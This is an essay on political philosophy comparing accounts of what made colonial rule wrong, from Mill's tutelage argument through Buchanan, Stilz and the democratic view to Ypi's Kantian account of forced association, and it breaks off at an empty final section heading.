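# Competing philosophical accounts of what made colonial rule wrong

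## What it means to ask why colonial rule was wrong

Colonial rule is rule by one political community over another that remains distinct and subordinate. From the sixteenth century onward European states ruled large parts of the Americas, Africa, Asia and the Pacific in this way, and Japan later did the same in Taiwan and Korea. Most of the African and Asian territories became independent in the decades after the Second World War. Almost everyone now agrees that the system was deeply unjust, as Moore observes in *Justice and Colonialism* (2016), a survey of the philosophical literature. But people disagree widely about what made it unjust.

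The atrocities committed under colonial rule, however extensive, leave open whether it was also wrong as a form of rule. In two decades of Spanish rule, the indigenous population of Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, fell from 250,000 to 15,000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism*. But murder, torture and enslavement are wrong wherever they happen, as Renzo (2019) points out in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*. A tyrant who does these things at home commits the same crimes.

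Suppose a colonial power exploits a territory, and after independence a local elite exploits the same people just as badly. Moore asks whether anything has changed. Anyone who thinks independence ended some wrong even in this case has to name a wrong other than exploitation.

The current debate took shape with Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), in which she set out to identify what was wrong with colonialism beyond its familiar horrors. Ypi grants that an account of the brutality would capture most of the wrong. But she worries that an account limited to brutality would give no grounds for objecting to subtler forms of colonial rule, such as that of a government that gave up massacre and forced labour but kept its colonies.

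### What counts as colonial rule

The United Nations Charter obliged members to report on territories they administered whose peoples did not yet govern themselves. The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation*, adopted in December 1960, set out how to identify these territories. Such a territory was geographically separate from the country administering it and ethnically or culturally distinct, and the case for including it was stronger if the relationship arbitrarily kept it subordinate. A territory could leave the category by becoming independent, freely associating with an independent state, or integrating with one on completely equal terms.

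Philosophers define colonialism in similar ways. Ypi defines it as the subjugation of one people to another, together with political and economic control of a dependent territory, and counts indigenous and tribal societies as peoples even where they had no state. Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, requires only that one political group bring a territorially distinct group under its control without consent. On this wider definition, a takeover is colonial even if the people brought into the state soon become full and equal citizens, whereas a definition that requires lasting subordination would class it as annexation.

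Butt (2013), in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism*, warns that a narrow definition of colonialism excludes peoples who describe their own experience as colonial, while a broad one includes almost any unequal relation between countries. Butt settles for three features that recur in descriptions of colonialism: domination, the imposition of a foreign culture, and exploitation. Historians often use "imperialism" for every kind of rule over other peoples and reserve "colonialism" for settlement, while most philosophers use "colonialism" for both. Moore follows the philosophers' usage but thinks that theories built to fit every case leave out the seizure of land, which was central to settler colonies and less so elsewhere.

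Ypi distinguishes three types of colonialism. In settler colonialism, people from the metropole (the ruling country) move in permanently and found their own communities, as in North America and Australia. In commercial colonialism, few people settle, and the territory serves mainly as a source of goods and resources. The British East India Company began this way, as a joint-stock company with a trading monopoly, and Moore recounts how it gradually gained jurisdiction over most of the Indian subcontinent. In "civilising" colonialism, the metropole claims to educate peoples it regards as backward. Ypi's examples include French rule in Indochina and Portuguese rule in Angola and Mozambique. The types overlap, as in Algeria, which had both a large population of French settlers and a civilising mission.

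A metropole could also govern more or less directly. Under direct rule its own officials run the administration, while under indirect rule local rulers stay in place and govern beneath it. British India had both. After the rebellion of 1857 the Crown took over the Company's territories and administered them itself, while Indian kings went on ruling the princely states, which held about 45 per cent of the subcontinent's area and 23 per cent of its population. According to *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir 2024), the Crown controlled the princely states' foreign and defence policy, could limit the size of their armies, and set rules on when and how they might communicate with one another. It left them considerable freedom over internal matters such as public services.

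The difference is one of degree, and it varied between empires. In the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*, Carl Müller-Crepon reports that two-thirds of the pre-colonial states in Britain's African colonies kept an indigenous ruler throughout the colonial period, compared with one-third in France's. Some theories of colonial wrong have difficulty accounting for indirect rule. For example, a theory that locates the wrong in foreigners writing the laws fits the directly ruled province of Bombay much better than the princely state of Hyderabad, where a subject could live under a familiar ruler and seldom meet a British official.

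### Four questions in one

"Why was colonial rule wrong?" can mean at least four things, and authors often slide from one to another.

- What was worst about it? A plausible answer is the killing, as on Hispaniola.
- What was wrong in every case? Ypi answers that colonial rule denies people equal and reciprocal terms of political association.
- What was wrong only in colonial cases? Renzo looks for a wrong that colonial rule does not share even with forcible annexation, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.
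- Which wrong explains the others? Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, answer that colonisers regarded the colonised as incapable of managing their own affairs.

Each question has its own terms. A practice is wrong in itself, or per se, if every instance is wrong because of what the practice is, whatever its effects. A contingent wrong usually or even always accompanied colonial rule but did not have to. A contingent wrong can still be grave. Weltman, who holds that colonial rule was only contingently wrong, ranks colonial projects among the worst things people have done to each other. A distinctive wrong sets colonial rule apart from other injustices. A fundamental wrong, in Agrawal and Buchanan's sense, is either the one from which the other serious wrongs derive or the breach of a more basic moral principle.

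Kidnapping is a parallel case. The worst thing about a particular kidnapping may be a beating. Every kidnapping involves the wrong of holding someone captive without any right to, but this wrong is not unique to kidnapping, since a police officer who knowingly locks up an innocent man also commits it. The kidnapper's view of the victim as a source of cash may explain both the beating and the captivity.

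These distinctions are hard to keep to. In *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026), Weltman accuses Agrawal and Buchanan of criticising rivals for bad answers to a question the rivals never asked. The most common mistake, though, is to confuse what is wrong in every colonial case with what is wrong only in colonial cases. Ypi calls colonialism a distinctive wrong, but thinks it shares one generic wrong with apartheid and seriously unequal alliances, and differs from them only in that the peoples involved are territorially separate. Renzo seeks a stronger kind of distinctiveness, and begins from the intuition that even a kindly colonial power would do wrong. That intuition supports the claim that something is wrong in every colonial case. A further argument, which Renzo goes on to supply, is needed to settle whether the same thing is wrong with annexation or domestic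 dictatorship.

### Benign colonial rule as a thought experiment

The main thought experiment in the debate is benign colonial rule, an imagined case in which the colonisers commit no atrocities, protect basic rights and make the ruled better off. Renzo asks whether colonial rule would still have been objectionable if colonisers had governed as their apologists described. He thinks it clearly would, and compares such colonisers to a slave's benevolent master, who does less harm than a cruel one but still has no right to own anyone.

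The method is to imagine colonial rule without the massacres, forced labour and theft, and ask whether it would still be objectionable. If so, those harms were not all that made it wrong, and a theory has to explain what else did. If not, colonial rule was contingently wrong, however gravely.

In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), Valentini imagines that Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without asking. Canadians keep their civil liberties and social services, and everyone has an equal say in the new union. Many people still feel that something is wrong, even though these Canadians are not a subordinate people. They have the equal rights that the General Assembly demanded of any integration between a territory and a state, but not the free and informed choice it also demanded. The example therefore isolates the missing consent from the standing inequality of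 most real colonies. Someone who sees nothing wrong in the Swedish takeover might still object to a benign ruler who kept the Canadians in a subordinate position.

The benefits in these arguments are stipulated, so they concede nothing about what real colonies achieved. Weltman thinks that some imaginary takeovers would be permissible, but adds that justifying a hypothetical case does not justify any actual one. The actual effects of colonial rule have to be established with empirical evidence. Iyer and Weir, for instance, compare Indian districts after adjusting for the British preference for annexing better farmland. They find that in 1991 the districts once under direct British rule had less access to middle schools, health centres and paved roads than the former princely states, but that the gap had closed by 2001. Since this compares two forms of British control, it cannot show how India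 would have fared without either.

A proven net benefit would not settle the moral question either. Butt points out that gains to people alive today may not make up for what their ancestors suffered, and that only the crudest consequentialism, which judges acts solely by their results, would treat an overall gain as a justification. Saeed (2024), in *'So, what's wrong with colonialism?'*, rejects weighing benefits against harms altogether, arguing that no amount of railway building could justify enslavement and mass murder.

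Valentini offers another reason to distrust the thought experiment about Sweden and Canada. She suggests that because real takeovers tend to be predatory and violent, a blanket rule against them is the best policy, and that intuitions people form from real cases mislead them about an imagined case without those features. She may be right about where the intuition comes from. But people's reactions to the kindly slave master also come from real slavery, and hardly anyone concludes that benevolent slavery would be unobjectionable. Deciding whether an intuition is sound requires an account of what the ruled lose, because its origin does not settle the question.

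Saeed objects to the subtraction because stripping colonialism down to a single essence, and treating that essence as enough to condemn it, may play down the violence and dispossession. He holds that the distinctive injustice can never be fully disconnected from the other harms, because it enabled and aggravated them. This seems right as a warning about emphasis, since a reader could easily come away from this literature knowing more about an imaginary conquest of Canada than about the real one of Algeria. Still, philosophers can consider the injustice apart from the other harms without claiming that they were separate in history. Saeed's objection is stronger on the question of which wrong explains the others. Subtraction cannot answer that question because it removes the connections we would have to trace.

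### Who suffers the wrong

Someone can call benign colonial rule wrong and still think that imposing it could sometimes be justified. A pro tanto wrong counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. One of Valentini's examples is jumping a queue in Britain. A father who pushes to the front at a pharmacy because his child cannot breathe does the right thing overall, but he still owes the other customers an apology. Colonial rule might be wrong in itself in this sense, so that something counts against every instance of it, even if stopping a genocide would justify a particular takeover.

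A harder question is whom benign colonial rule would wrong, since by stipulation each person's basic rights are safe and the ruled are better off. The victim might be the people as a whole, in which case it matters what kind of group a people is. Some groups, such as the passengers at a bus stop, are merely sets of individuals. Others are group agents, organised so that they can make decisions and act on them as one, as a state does when it signs a treaty. A group agent's decisions may differ from what its members want. Renzo cites the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group deciding by majority vote can end up acting as none of its members intended.

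Renzo gives the example of a couple deciding how to bring up their children. They disagree, and an outsider forces on them the plan that the husband favoured. He gets the result he wanted, but he still loses something because the couple no longer decide together.

Normative individualism is the view that groups matter morally only through the interests of the individuals in them. On this view, the outsider has not wronged the family as a thing in its own right. If a choir disbands because all its singers have grown tired of it, and nobody outside will miss it, there is no victim. Valentini applies the view to a tyranny whose officials oppose a foreign takeover that their subjects would welcome. The tyrannical state may well be a group agent with a will of its own, but for a normative individualist its refusal has no moral weight by itself.

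A philosopher who thinks that benign colonial rule would be wrong must therefore either give up normative individualism, and hold that a ruler can wrong a people without setting back the interests of anyone in it, or find an interest of individuals that even the kindest foreign ruler sets back. Renzo takes the second option, since his example relies on each parent's interest in a shared decision. Much of the disagreement since 2013 is about whether people have such an interest in politics, where they share decisions with millions of strangers, and how much it matters compared with good government.

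One way to test any account of why colonial rule was wrong is to apply it to colonial rule that really benefits the ruled. Another is to apply it to an AI hegemon, which is a state (or a coalition it leads) whose advantage in artificial intelligence lets it decide matters for other peoples without their agreement.

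## Bad government and missing votes as the explanation, 1859 to 2009

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher best known for defending individual liberty, worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended colonial rule on the condition that it improved the peoples under it. In *On Liberty* (1859), whose first chapter appears in the Modern History Sourcebook, he argues that society may force an adult to act only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. But he exempts children from this principle, along with societies he considers backward, whose peoples he likens to children. He says a despot may rule such a society "provided the end be their improvement" and the despot's methods actually achieve it. This condition excludes rulers who mean well but fail, and rulers who do some good by accident while pursuing profit. The exemption ends once a people can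 improve through free discussion.

Two years later, in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill applied this exemption to the British Empire. He thought the colonies in Canada and Australia were ready for representative government, and that they should run their own internal affairs and be free to leave if they wished. He thought India was not ready, and that British rule there was legitimate if it did more than any other form of government would to help Indians reach "a higher stage of improvement". This condition is stricter than the one in *On Liberty*, because some improvement is not enough if another government would have achieved more. Mill called rulers who did not even aim at improvement "selfish usurpers".

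Mill doubted that Britain could do what he asked of it. He argued that good government is best secured by making rulers answer to the people they govern, but the rulers of India answered to a British public that knew almost nothing about the place. Foreign officials depended on local informants and tended to trust the most servile. British settlers who resented any protection for Indians could get a hearing in Britain, while the poorest Indians could not. Mill hoped that a permanent corps of trained administrators, like the Company's, would do better than politicians in London, though he admitted that the circumstances ruled out really good government. Yet he gave Indians no say in deciding whether British rule was improving their country or when they would be ready to do without it, even though, by his own account, foreigners were badly placed to judge either.

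### The mandates and Resolution 1514

After the First World War, an international body took on part of the judging. The victorious powers held former German and Ottoman territories as "mandates" under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described their inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization". It set three grades of control:

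- Some formerly Ottoman communities had provisional recognition as independent nations, with a mandatory power to advise and assist them.
- In Central Africa the mandatory ran the administration itself, and had to guarantee freedom of religion and suppress the slave trade and the traffic in arms and liquor.
- South West Africa and some Pacific islands came under the mandatory's own laws, as part of its territory.

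Every mandatory had to report each year to the League's Council, and a permanent commission examined the reports.

The historian Susan Pedersen studied how the mandate system worked in all fourteen territories. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), she says that mandates were generally not governed better than colonies. The commission, whose members came mostly from imperial powers, could receive petitions and question officials but could not enforce its advice. She concludes that the system's main effect was to make the government of these territories an international matter, which in time affected how legitimate empire seemed.

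The League's leading figures disagreed about whether tutelage would end. The American president Woodrow Wilson thought that colonised peoples could govern themselves after a long period of development, while the South African statesman Jan Smuts doubted that they would ever do so in the European sense. Britain's decision to declare a mandate ready depended as much on its own interests as on conditions in the territory. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation, Britain found the League's oversight of Iraq so burdensome that it preferred to declare the country fit for statehood in 1932 and keep its military and economic hold over it.

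The United Nations abandoned the test of readiness altogether in the General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), also known as Resolution 1514. The declaration states that a territory's political, economic, social or educational unreadiness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of these territories, without conditions. Even an honest claim of unreadiness therefore could not justify delay, although the word "pretext" could suggest that only dishonest claims were ruled out. Under the declaration, even a colonial government that fully met Mill's condition would have had to give up power.

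The resolution is less clear about why colonial rule is wrong. It condemns "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" together as a denial of human rights, and adds that colonialism holds back development and threatens peace. But a colony might be free of exploitation, or even develop quickly, and still be subject to an alien power. Philosophers had to work out whether ruling such a colony would be wrong.

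### Colonial governments as unjust governments

The simplest explanation is that colonial rule was wrong because colonial governments treated their subjects unjustly. This keeps Mill's concern with results but reverses his verdict. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, calls this the instrumentalist view, since it holds that a government's value depends on what it delivers. Her main example is the American philosopher Allen Buchanan's theory in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), published two decades before he and Agrawal traced the fundamental wrong to disrespect.

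Buchanan's theory starts from the general question of when anyone is morally justified in wielding political power. *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan 2002) deliberately leaves open whether a military occupier could qualify, because a theory of legitimacy should also apply where a state has collapsed and someone must restore order. Under the 2004 test, a government must do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, and must do so by means that respect human rights. Buchanan's list of basic rights includes life, physical security, subsistence, freedom from enslavement, fair legal process, freedom of religion and expression, and freedom from persecution on grounds such as race or sex.

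On this view, self-determination is a remedy for injustice, so a people has no claim to break away from a government that passes the test. Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, lists the three injustices that Buchanan thinks can justify seceding without the state's agreement: violations of human rights, unjust annexation, and systematic breach of earlier agreements on self-government. Seymour accepts that unilateral secession needs some such ground. But he argues that nations also have a primary right to self-determination, which does not depend on a previous injustice and entitles them to govern themselves within a larger state.

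The instrumentalist view best explains cases like the Congo Free State. From 1884 to 1908 the territory was the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium, whose officials forced its inhabitants to collect wild rubber. As Stilz recounts, they held men's families hostage until the men brought in their quotas, and when a district fell short they had its people tortured and raped. Up to half the population had died by the time Leopold's rule ended. These abuses are enough to explain why the Congolese were entitled to be rid of him, without a theory of collective self-determination.

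The view also applies to less extreme cases. Almost every European colony had a legal system that discriminated by race, and many relied on forced labour long after Leopold's rule. It is hard to think of a real colony that would pass Buchanan's test, so an instrumentalist can condemn nearly everything that anti-colonial movements fought against.

This account has trouble with colonies that might have met its standard for good government. From the late nineteenth century, campaigners such as the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society pressed for an end to forced labour and other abuses while accepting colonial rule itself. In 1934 a French critic of forced labour explained that he wanted to purify colonisation because he thought it just in principle. Stilz asks what an instrumentalist could say if reformers like these had succeeded. On the instrumentalist view, a foreign government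 that protects basic rights has the same standing as a domestic one that does so, and its subjects have no further complaint. Stilz thinks they plainly do. In her terms, people are "takers" who benefit or suffer from their institutions, but also "makers" with an interest in deciding together how to run their common life. A convinced instrumentalist can consistently reply that benign colonial rule would not be wrong at all, and the case of the reformed colony does not refute this. But anyone who gives this reply has to accept that the colonial reformers were right in principle and disagree with them only about the facts.

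Buchanan can also condemn a well-run colony under his non-usurpation clause, which makes a government illegitimate if it arose by destroying or displacing a legitimate state through serious injustice. That seems to cover conquest, but Stilz doubts that it covers much of colonial history. Many pre-colonial peoples had sophisticated systems of government, but not states that met Buchanan's standard for protecting rights, so overthrowing them may not have counted as usurpation. Buchanan also suggests disregarding conquests before 1945, by which time the colonial powers had acquired all their colonies.

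Some cut-off is hard to avoid, because nearly every state holds land it once conquered, as France holds Languedoc. But a date late enough to exempt the United States' annexation of Hawaii in 1898 also exempts most of the European conquest of Africa. The clause also fits poorly with the rest of the theory. If protecting human rights justifies political power, it is unclear why it should matter so much how a rights-protecting government took office.

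Buchanan could give a stronger reply. In the 2002 article he holds that if a society has the institutions needed for democratic authorisation, a government without that authorisation is not legitimate. A reformed colony would probably have had those institutions, since a country with working courts and an honest civil service can usually hold an election. Its government would then have been illegitimate because it was unelected, even if it governed justly in every other way.

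### Subjects without a vote

John Plamenatz, an Oxford political theorist, had already defended that explanation. In *On Alien Rule and Self-Government* (1960), he argued that if governments should answer to the governed, one people must not impose its rule on another. "Alien rule and democracy are clearly incompatible," he wrote. Mill had valued accountability mainly as a safeguard against bad government. On the democratic view, accountability matters in its own right, so good results cannot make up for its absence.

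Plamenatz also examined the old question of when a colony was ready for self-government. The philosopher Richard Wollheim, reviewing the book in The Spectator's *Two Minds* (1960), praised him for separating the criteria people used to judge readiness, and for asking whether they expected the successor states to be democratic or merely efficient. The distinction between democratic and efficient government is awkward for the democratic view. Suppose a colony is likely to become a competent local dictatorship after independence. Its people will have no more votes than before, so if missing votes were the whole wrong, independence would not end it. Yet Resolution 1514 did not make independence conditional on later elections, and few people think it should have.

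Why should missing votes be a wrong in themselves? One popular answer is the public equality argument, which holds that denying people the vote marks them publicly as inferior. Stilz finds three versions of it:

- Jeremy Waldron argues that each person has a view about justice that deserves consideration, and that exclusion treats it as worthless.
- For Charles Beitz, citizens have an interest in seeing their equal status recognised in the way decisions are made.
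- Thomas Christiano thinks that justice must be visible, and that people whose opinions count for nothing may reasonably suspect that their interests count for little too.

A democrat does not have to hold that a majority may do whatever it likes, and can require respect for human rights as well as fair procedures.

The argument fits colonial history well. In the 1890s, some Indians sat on local and provincial councils, but Indians elected no national legislature. It is debatable whether an independent India would have protected rights better then. A democrat does not need to settle this, because excluding Indians would have been a public insult even if British officials had governed impeccably. The democratic view therefore condemns a reformed colony that would pass Buchanan's basic test.

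### France annexes Libya

Stilz tests the democratic view with an imaginary version of the Libyan uprising of 2011. Instead of supporting the rebels, France overthrows Muammar Qaddafi, occupies the country and annexes it, as it began to annex Algeria in 1830. It then governs justly and gives all Libyans the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. Stilz believes the Libyans would still have a claim to their own political community.

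The public equality argument seems unable to support that claim. Under Qaddafi the Libyans had no real vote, so on the democratic view they were not a self-governing people whose decisions France had to respect. Each Libyan had only an individual right to take part in making the laws. France has met that demand, and nobody is a second-class citizen. As far as public equality goes, a democratic Libya and a democratic union of France and Libya are equally good.

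An obvious objection is that the annexation itself was undemocratic, whatever came after. Stilz therefore adds a referendum, held beforehand in France and Libya together, in which a majority made up almost entirely of metropolitan French votes in favour. By her figures, the union would have about 72 million people, 6 million of them Libyan. If everyone voted and every Libyan voted no, the proposal would still pass with the support of about 55 per cent of the French. The result still looks like a takeover, even though each Libyan had a vote equal to anyone else's. A referendum in Libya alone would have rejected the annexation and been just as fair to each person who took part. The right to an equal vote does not determine which referendum should count, because it does not specify who should vote together.

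The Libyans might complain that their votes have lost weight, since each is now one among 72 million. Stilz answers that a single vote has almost no chance of deciding an election in any large country, and that Libyans in the union would be no worse off in this respect than Americans or Germans. She is right about individual votes, but the Libyans taken together have lost power, because they were the whole electorate and are now a twelfth of it. Anyone who objects to that loss is already treating them as a group with a claim of its own.

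A democrat can also object that the example is not a case of colonial rule. The annexed Libyans are equal citizens, whereas colonial rule, on the definition most of this debate needs, keeps the ruled subordinate. Missing votes might then explain what was wrong with every real colony, while something else could explain what was wrong with the annexation. This is a fair defence of the view as an account of colonial wrong, but the view does less well as an account of decolonisation. It implies that a metropole could have answered every demand for independence by extending the vote, whether or not the colony wanted to stay.

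The Libya case is just as hard for Buchanan. Qaddafi's government was a poor protector of human rights, so France did not displace a legitimate state, and France's own government passes Buchanan's test. Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, calls such cases "ideal takeovers" and offers a reply on behalf of functionalism, the view that a state's rights over territory depend solely on how well it does its job. He compares unjust states to individual attackers, who lose protection against force only in proportion to the threat they pose. Similarly, a state that commits injustices may lose its right against economic sanctions while keeping its right against military occupation. A regime that abuses its people could therefore be open to outside intervention without other states gaining a right to take its territory.

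Taylor's proposal improves on a single threshold below which a state forfeits everything. It still depends on the judgement that annexing Libya would be a much more serious interference than removing Qaddafi and leaving. Most people would agree, but if annexation would protect Libyans' rights just as well and also give them votes, the judgement needs an explanation of why permanent union with France would be so much worse for them.

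### Ireland and Algeria

Stilz also gives two real examples of peoples who had the vote and wanted to leave. Under the Act of Union of 1801, Ireland sent its own members to the British House of Commons until most of it became independent in 1922. In the 1950s France extended full citizenship, with the vote, to all adults in Algeria. Stilz says it is hard to see why either had a claim to independence on the public equality argument. How far the examples support her depends on how equal the representation was.

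Voting in Algeria was very unequal until almost the end of French rule. From 1947 the territory had an assembly with two electoral colleges, each electing half the members. One was for Europeans and a small number of Muslims, the other for the rest of the Muslim population. Muslims outnumbered Europeans by more than eight to one, and officials rigged the elections of 1948. A single electorate replaced the two colleges only in 1958, nearly four years into the war of independence. An Algerian who took up arms in 1954 could have justified it by the public equality argument alone. The last four years of French rule fit Stilz's description better, but votes granted during a war, under military occupation, are weak evidence of what equal citizenship would have been like.

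Ireland was also underrepresented at first. In 1801 it had about a third of the United Kingdom's population but 100 of the 658 seats in the Commons, and Catholics, who were most of the Irish, could not sit there until 1829. By 1910 the imbalance had reversed, and Ireland had 103 of 670 seats with about a tenth of the population. Yet candidates who wanted a separate Irish parliament won most of the Irish seats at every general election from 1885 onward, and in 1918 a party demanding full independence won 73 of 105. Irish grievances went back centuries and many were about land and religion, so Ireland is not a pure case either. But it shows that a people can have more than its share of seats in a common parliament and still want a parliament of its own.

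Democrats sometimes reply that equal votes are not enough for a minority that keeps losing on the matters it cares about most. That would give the Irish a complaint, and perhaps a claim to autonomy. But many minorities keep losing, including the supporters of small parties scattered across a country, and nobody thinks they should have their own parliament. The reply works for Ireland only if there is some reason to count the Irish separately.

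### A claim that belongs to the group

Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman had already concluded in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009) that decolonisation was mainly about a collective right of self-determination. They hold that this right belongs to the group and does not reduce to its members' individual rights to vote. By analogy, if a court merges a jury of twelve into a jury of 144, each of the original jurors keeps an equal vote, but the twelve can no longer return a verdict of their own. In the joint referendum, the Libyans likewise have equal votes but lose the power to decide as a group.

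A people's right to decide separately explains what neither bad government nor missing votes could, and a normative individualist can accept it. A jury's twelve members hold their power jointly, but that power exists for the sake of defendants and the public, who are individuals. A people's right could likewise rest on the interests of the individuals in it. The right is also very general. Altman and Wellman use it to defend a state's control over immigration, and it would forbid a forced merger of two equal democracies as firmly as it forbids a colony. Violating it is therefore a wrong that colonial rule shares with annexation, and any wrong distinctive to colonial rule would need another explanation.

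The claim also has to belong to the right group. Altman and Wellman, whom Taylor counts among the functionalists, judge states by how well they protect human rights, and Qaddafi's state would have failed that test. If the Libyans still had a claim against France, it must have belonged to the people and held despite their government's failings. In other places, it is harder to identify the people who hold the claim. Before the British came, India was divided into many kingdoms, and the population that became independent in 1947 was partly a product of British rule. The UN General Assembly avoided the problem in 1960 by condemning any attempt to break up a country's territory, which in practice meant keeping the borders that the colonisers had drawn.

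Even where the borders are clear, some people inside them will not want what the group wants. A Libyan who trusts Paris more than Tripoli, and would have voted for the union, loses something she values when her neighbours' decision prevails. Telling her that the right belongs to the group does not by itself give her a reason to care about that right.

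## Forced association on unequal terms, and the dispute over land, from 2013

Ypi holds that colonial rule was wrong because it created and kept up a political association that denied its members equal and reciprocal terms. On this account, a Libyan who would gladly have voted to join France can still object that France did not ask. A reader can accept this without believing that nations have a right to govern themselves or that the colonised had a right to their land. Ypi says little against nationalism, and allows at the end that readers who reject her account may find that nationalists have a point. She mostly criticises the idea that colonisers did wrong by violating territorial rights, by which she means rights to make law for an area, to use its resources, and to control who and what crosses its borders.

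### Theories of land that justified taking it

Her objection is partly historical. The writers who worked out how people come to own land also used their theories to defend settlement. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist, argued in 1625 that foreigners may take uncultivated ground inside another people's territory, because nobody really occupies it. John Locke held in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people come to own land by working it. He accepted that an American Indian owned the deer he killed, but did not think hunting made him the owner of the forest. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel added in 1758 that peoples who lived by hunting and herding held more land than they needed, and could not complain if more crowded nations settled on part of it.

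These writers were partly wrong about the facts. The English colonists at Jamestown and Plymouth, for example, escaped starvation because Indians brought them corn and taught them to plant it. But Ypi thinks the argument for settlement still holds once the facts are corrected. Locke required anyone who takes land to leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the proviso. If the proviso still applies after land has an owner, a people that acquired its territory properly may have to give some of it up when needy strangers arrive. The people could answer that its identity depends on keeping the land. Ypi replies that this is a nationalist answer, inconsistent with a theory that gives everyone a claim to a fair share of the earth.

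Theories that base territorial rights on good government have a different weakness. If a state holds its territory because it delivers justice, a people without such a state has no territorial right for a coloniser to violate. Less than fifty years after Columbus's first voyage, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria reported an argument of this form: if the Indians could not run a proper commonwealth, the Spanish crown could rightfully govern them for their own good. In Ypi's view, Buchanan's non-usurpation clause can block this argument only if the conquered people had a right to their territory that did not depend on governing well, in which case good government no longer explains why colonisation was wrong.

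Ypi also considers the modest claim that people may stay where they have built their lives. She thinks that a right to stay leaves open who should govern the place. The right also does little to explain what was wrong with commercial colonialism, in which the inhabitants often stayed. The British East India Company began as an association of a little over a hundred merchants who wanted to sail an ocean they regarded as open to all. It set up its first trading posts with the agreement of Indian authorities, so anyone who looks only for stolen land will miss what went wrong there until very late.

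### Kant on traders and treaties

Ypi finds a better starting point in Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher, who attacked the European trading companies in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant thought that everyone has a right to visit foreign countries and propose dealings with their inhabitants, and that the inhabitants should not treat a visitor as an enemy just for trying. He condemned the pirates of the Barbary Coast, who enslaved stranded sailors. But he thought the commercial states of Europe were far worse, because for them visiting a country meant conquering it. In the East Indies they brought in soldiers on the pretext of setting up trading posts, and war, famine and oppression followed. Kant praised China and Japan for restricting European visitors after some experience of them.

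On this view, the companies had a right to arrive and make an offer, but they wronged the people they found by how they treated them. Kant's criticism also covers nonviolent dealings. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that newcomers need a contract to settle on land that herding or hunting peoples depend on, and that the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance of what they are giving up.

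Ypi applies this to the Treaty of Waitangi, which British officials and Maori leaders signed in 1840. In the English text the chiefs ceded all their rights and powers of sovereignty to the Queen. In the Maori text they gave up only "the government over their land", and the Queen promised to protect the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which is close to what we would now call sovereignty. The British therefore thought they had acquired a sovereignty that the Maori signatories thought they had largely kept.

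Some historians blame such episodes on incompatible ideas of property, since English settlers treated land as something to buy outright while many indigenous peoples saw a deed as a provisional agreement about use. Ypi thinks this explanation can easily be overstated. William Penn's colonists negotiated with the Lenape and Susquehannock through mediators who learned the other side's customs and attended its ceremonies, and they reached agreements that both sides understood. The misunderstandings elsewhere were therefore at least partly a choice.

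### The duty to associate

Ypi develops a positive duty from Kant's criticism. When two political groups from different territories first make contact, each must refrain from hostility, deal with the other as an equal, and help set up an association whose rules reflect that equality. The terms are equal if everyone affected has a say, and reciprocal if the claims that one side gains match those it grants. If Dutch merchants could buy warehouses in Java, for instance, Javanese merchants would need comparable rights in Amsterdam. The association need not be a common state. Peoples who only trade may need just a few trade rules, while peoples who share a valley need more.

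Claims to territory stay provisional until such an association exists. Ypi compares them to a friend's liking for red clothes, which someone choosing a birthday present should take into account even though other colours are worth wearing too. Similarly, an association should usually accommodate a people's attachment to its land, but that attachment does not by itself give them a right to keep others out.

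An association can violate this ideal in how it begins or in how it operates. Ypi argues that colonial rule always violates it in how it begins, because one side imposes the association on the other. Most historical colonies also violated it in how they operated, because the colonisers continued to make the rules alone.

A coloniser might reply that if there is a duty to associate, others may enforce it. Ypi answers by imagining two people, Susan and Lina, who ought to discuss the terms of an association, but Lina refuses. Her refusal may be morally wrong, but Susan may not assault her to make her talk, because a conversation that begins with an assault is no longer one between equals. An offer that one side can impose by force is a threat, even if the association it promises would be fair. Lina's right to defend herself entitles her to resist, whether or not she owns anything.

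Kant thought that individuals living without a state may force one another into one, but that an organised people may not force another people into a shared state. Ypi suspects his reason was that individuals outside any state have no settled rights to appeal to, whereas an organised people already has institutions that secure some rights for its members.

The emphasis on consent raises a problem for ordinary states, since hardly anyone has consented to live in one. Ypi replies that colonial rule resembles a forced marriage, while citizenship resembles being a child in a family. Children do not choose their parents, but they grow up and take over running the household. Similarly, citizens start out under laws they did not choose, but they can change them together.

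The comparison works for the first generation of a conquered people but less well for their grandchildren, who were born into the association just as the conquerors' grandchildren were. Any complaint the conquered people's grandchildren still have must be about the terms on which they now live, and Ypi in effect accepts this. She adds that many states contain groups who were once forced to join and still have less say than their fellow citizens, and she condemns their position for the same reason she condemns a colony's.

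### When time cures the wrong, and why kindness does not

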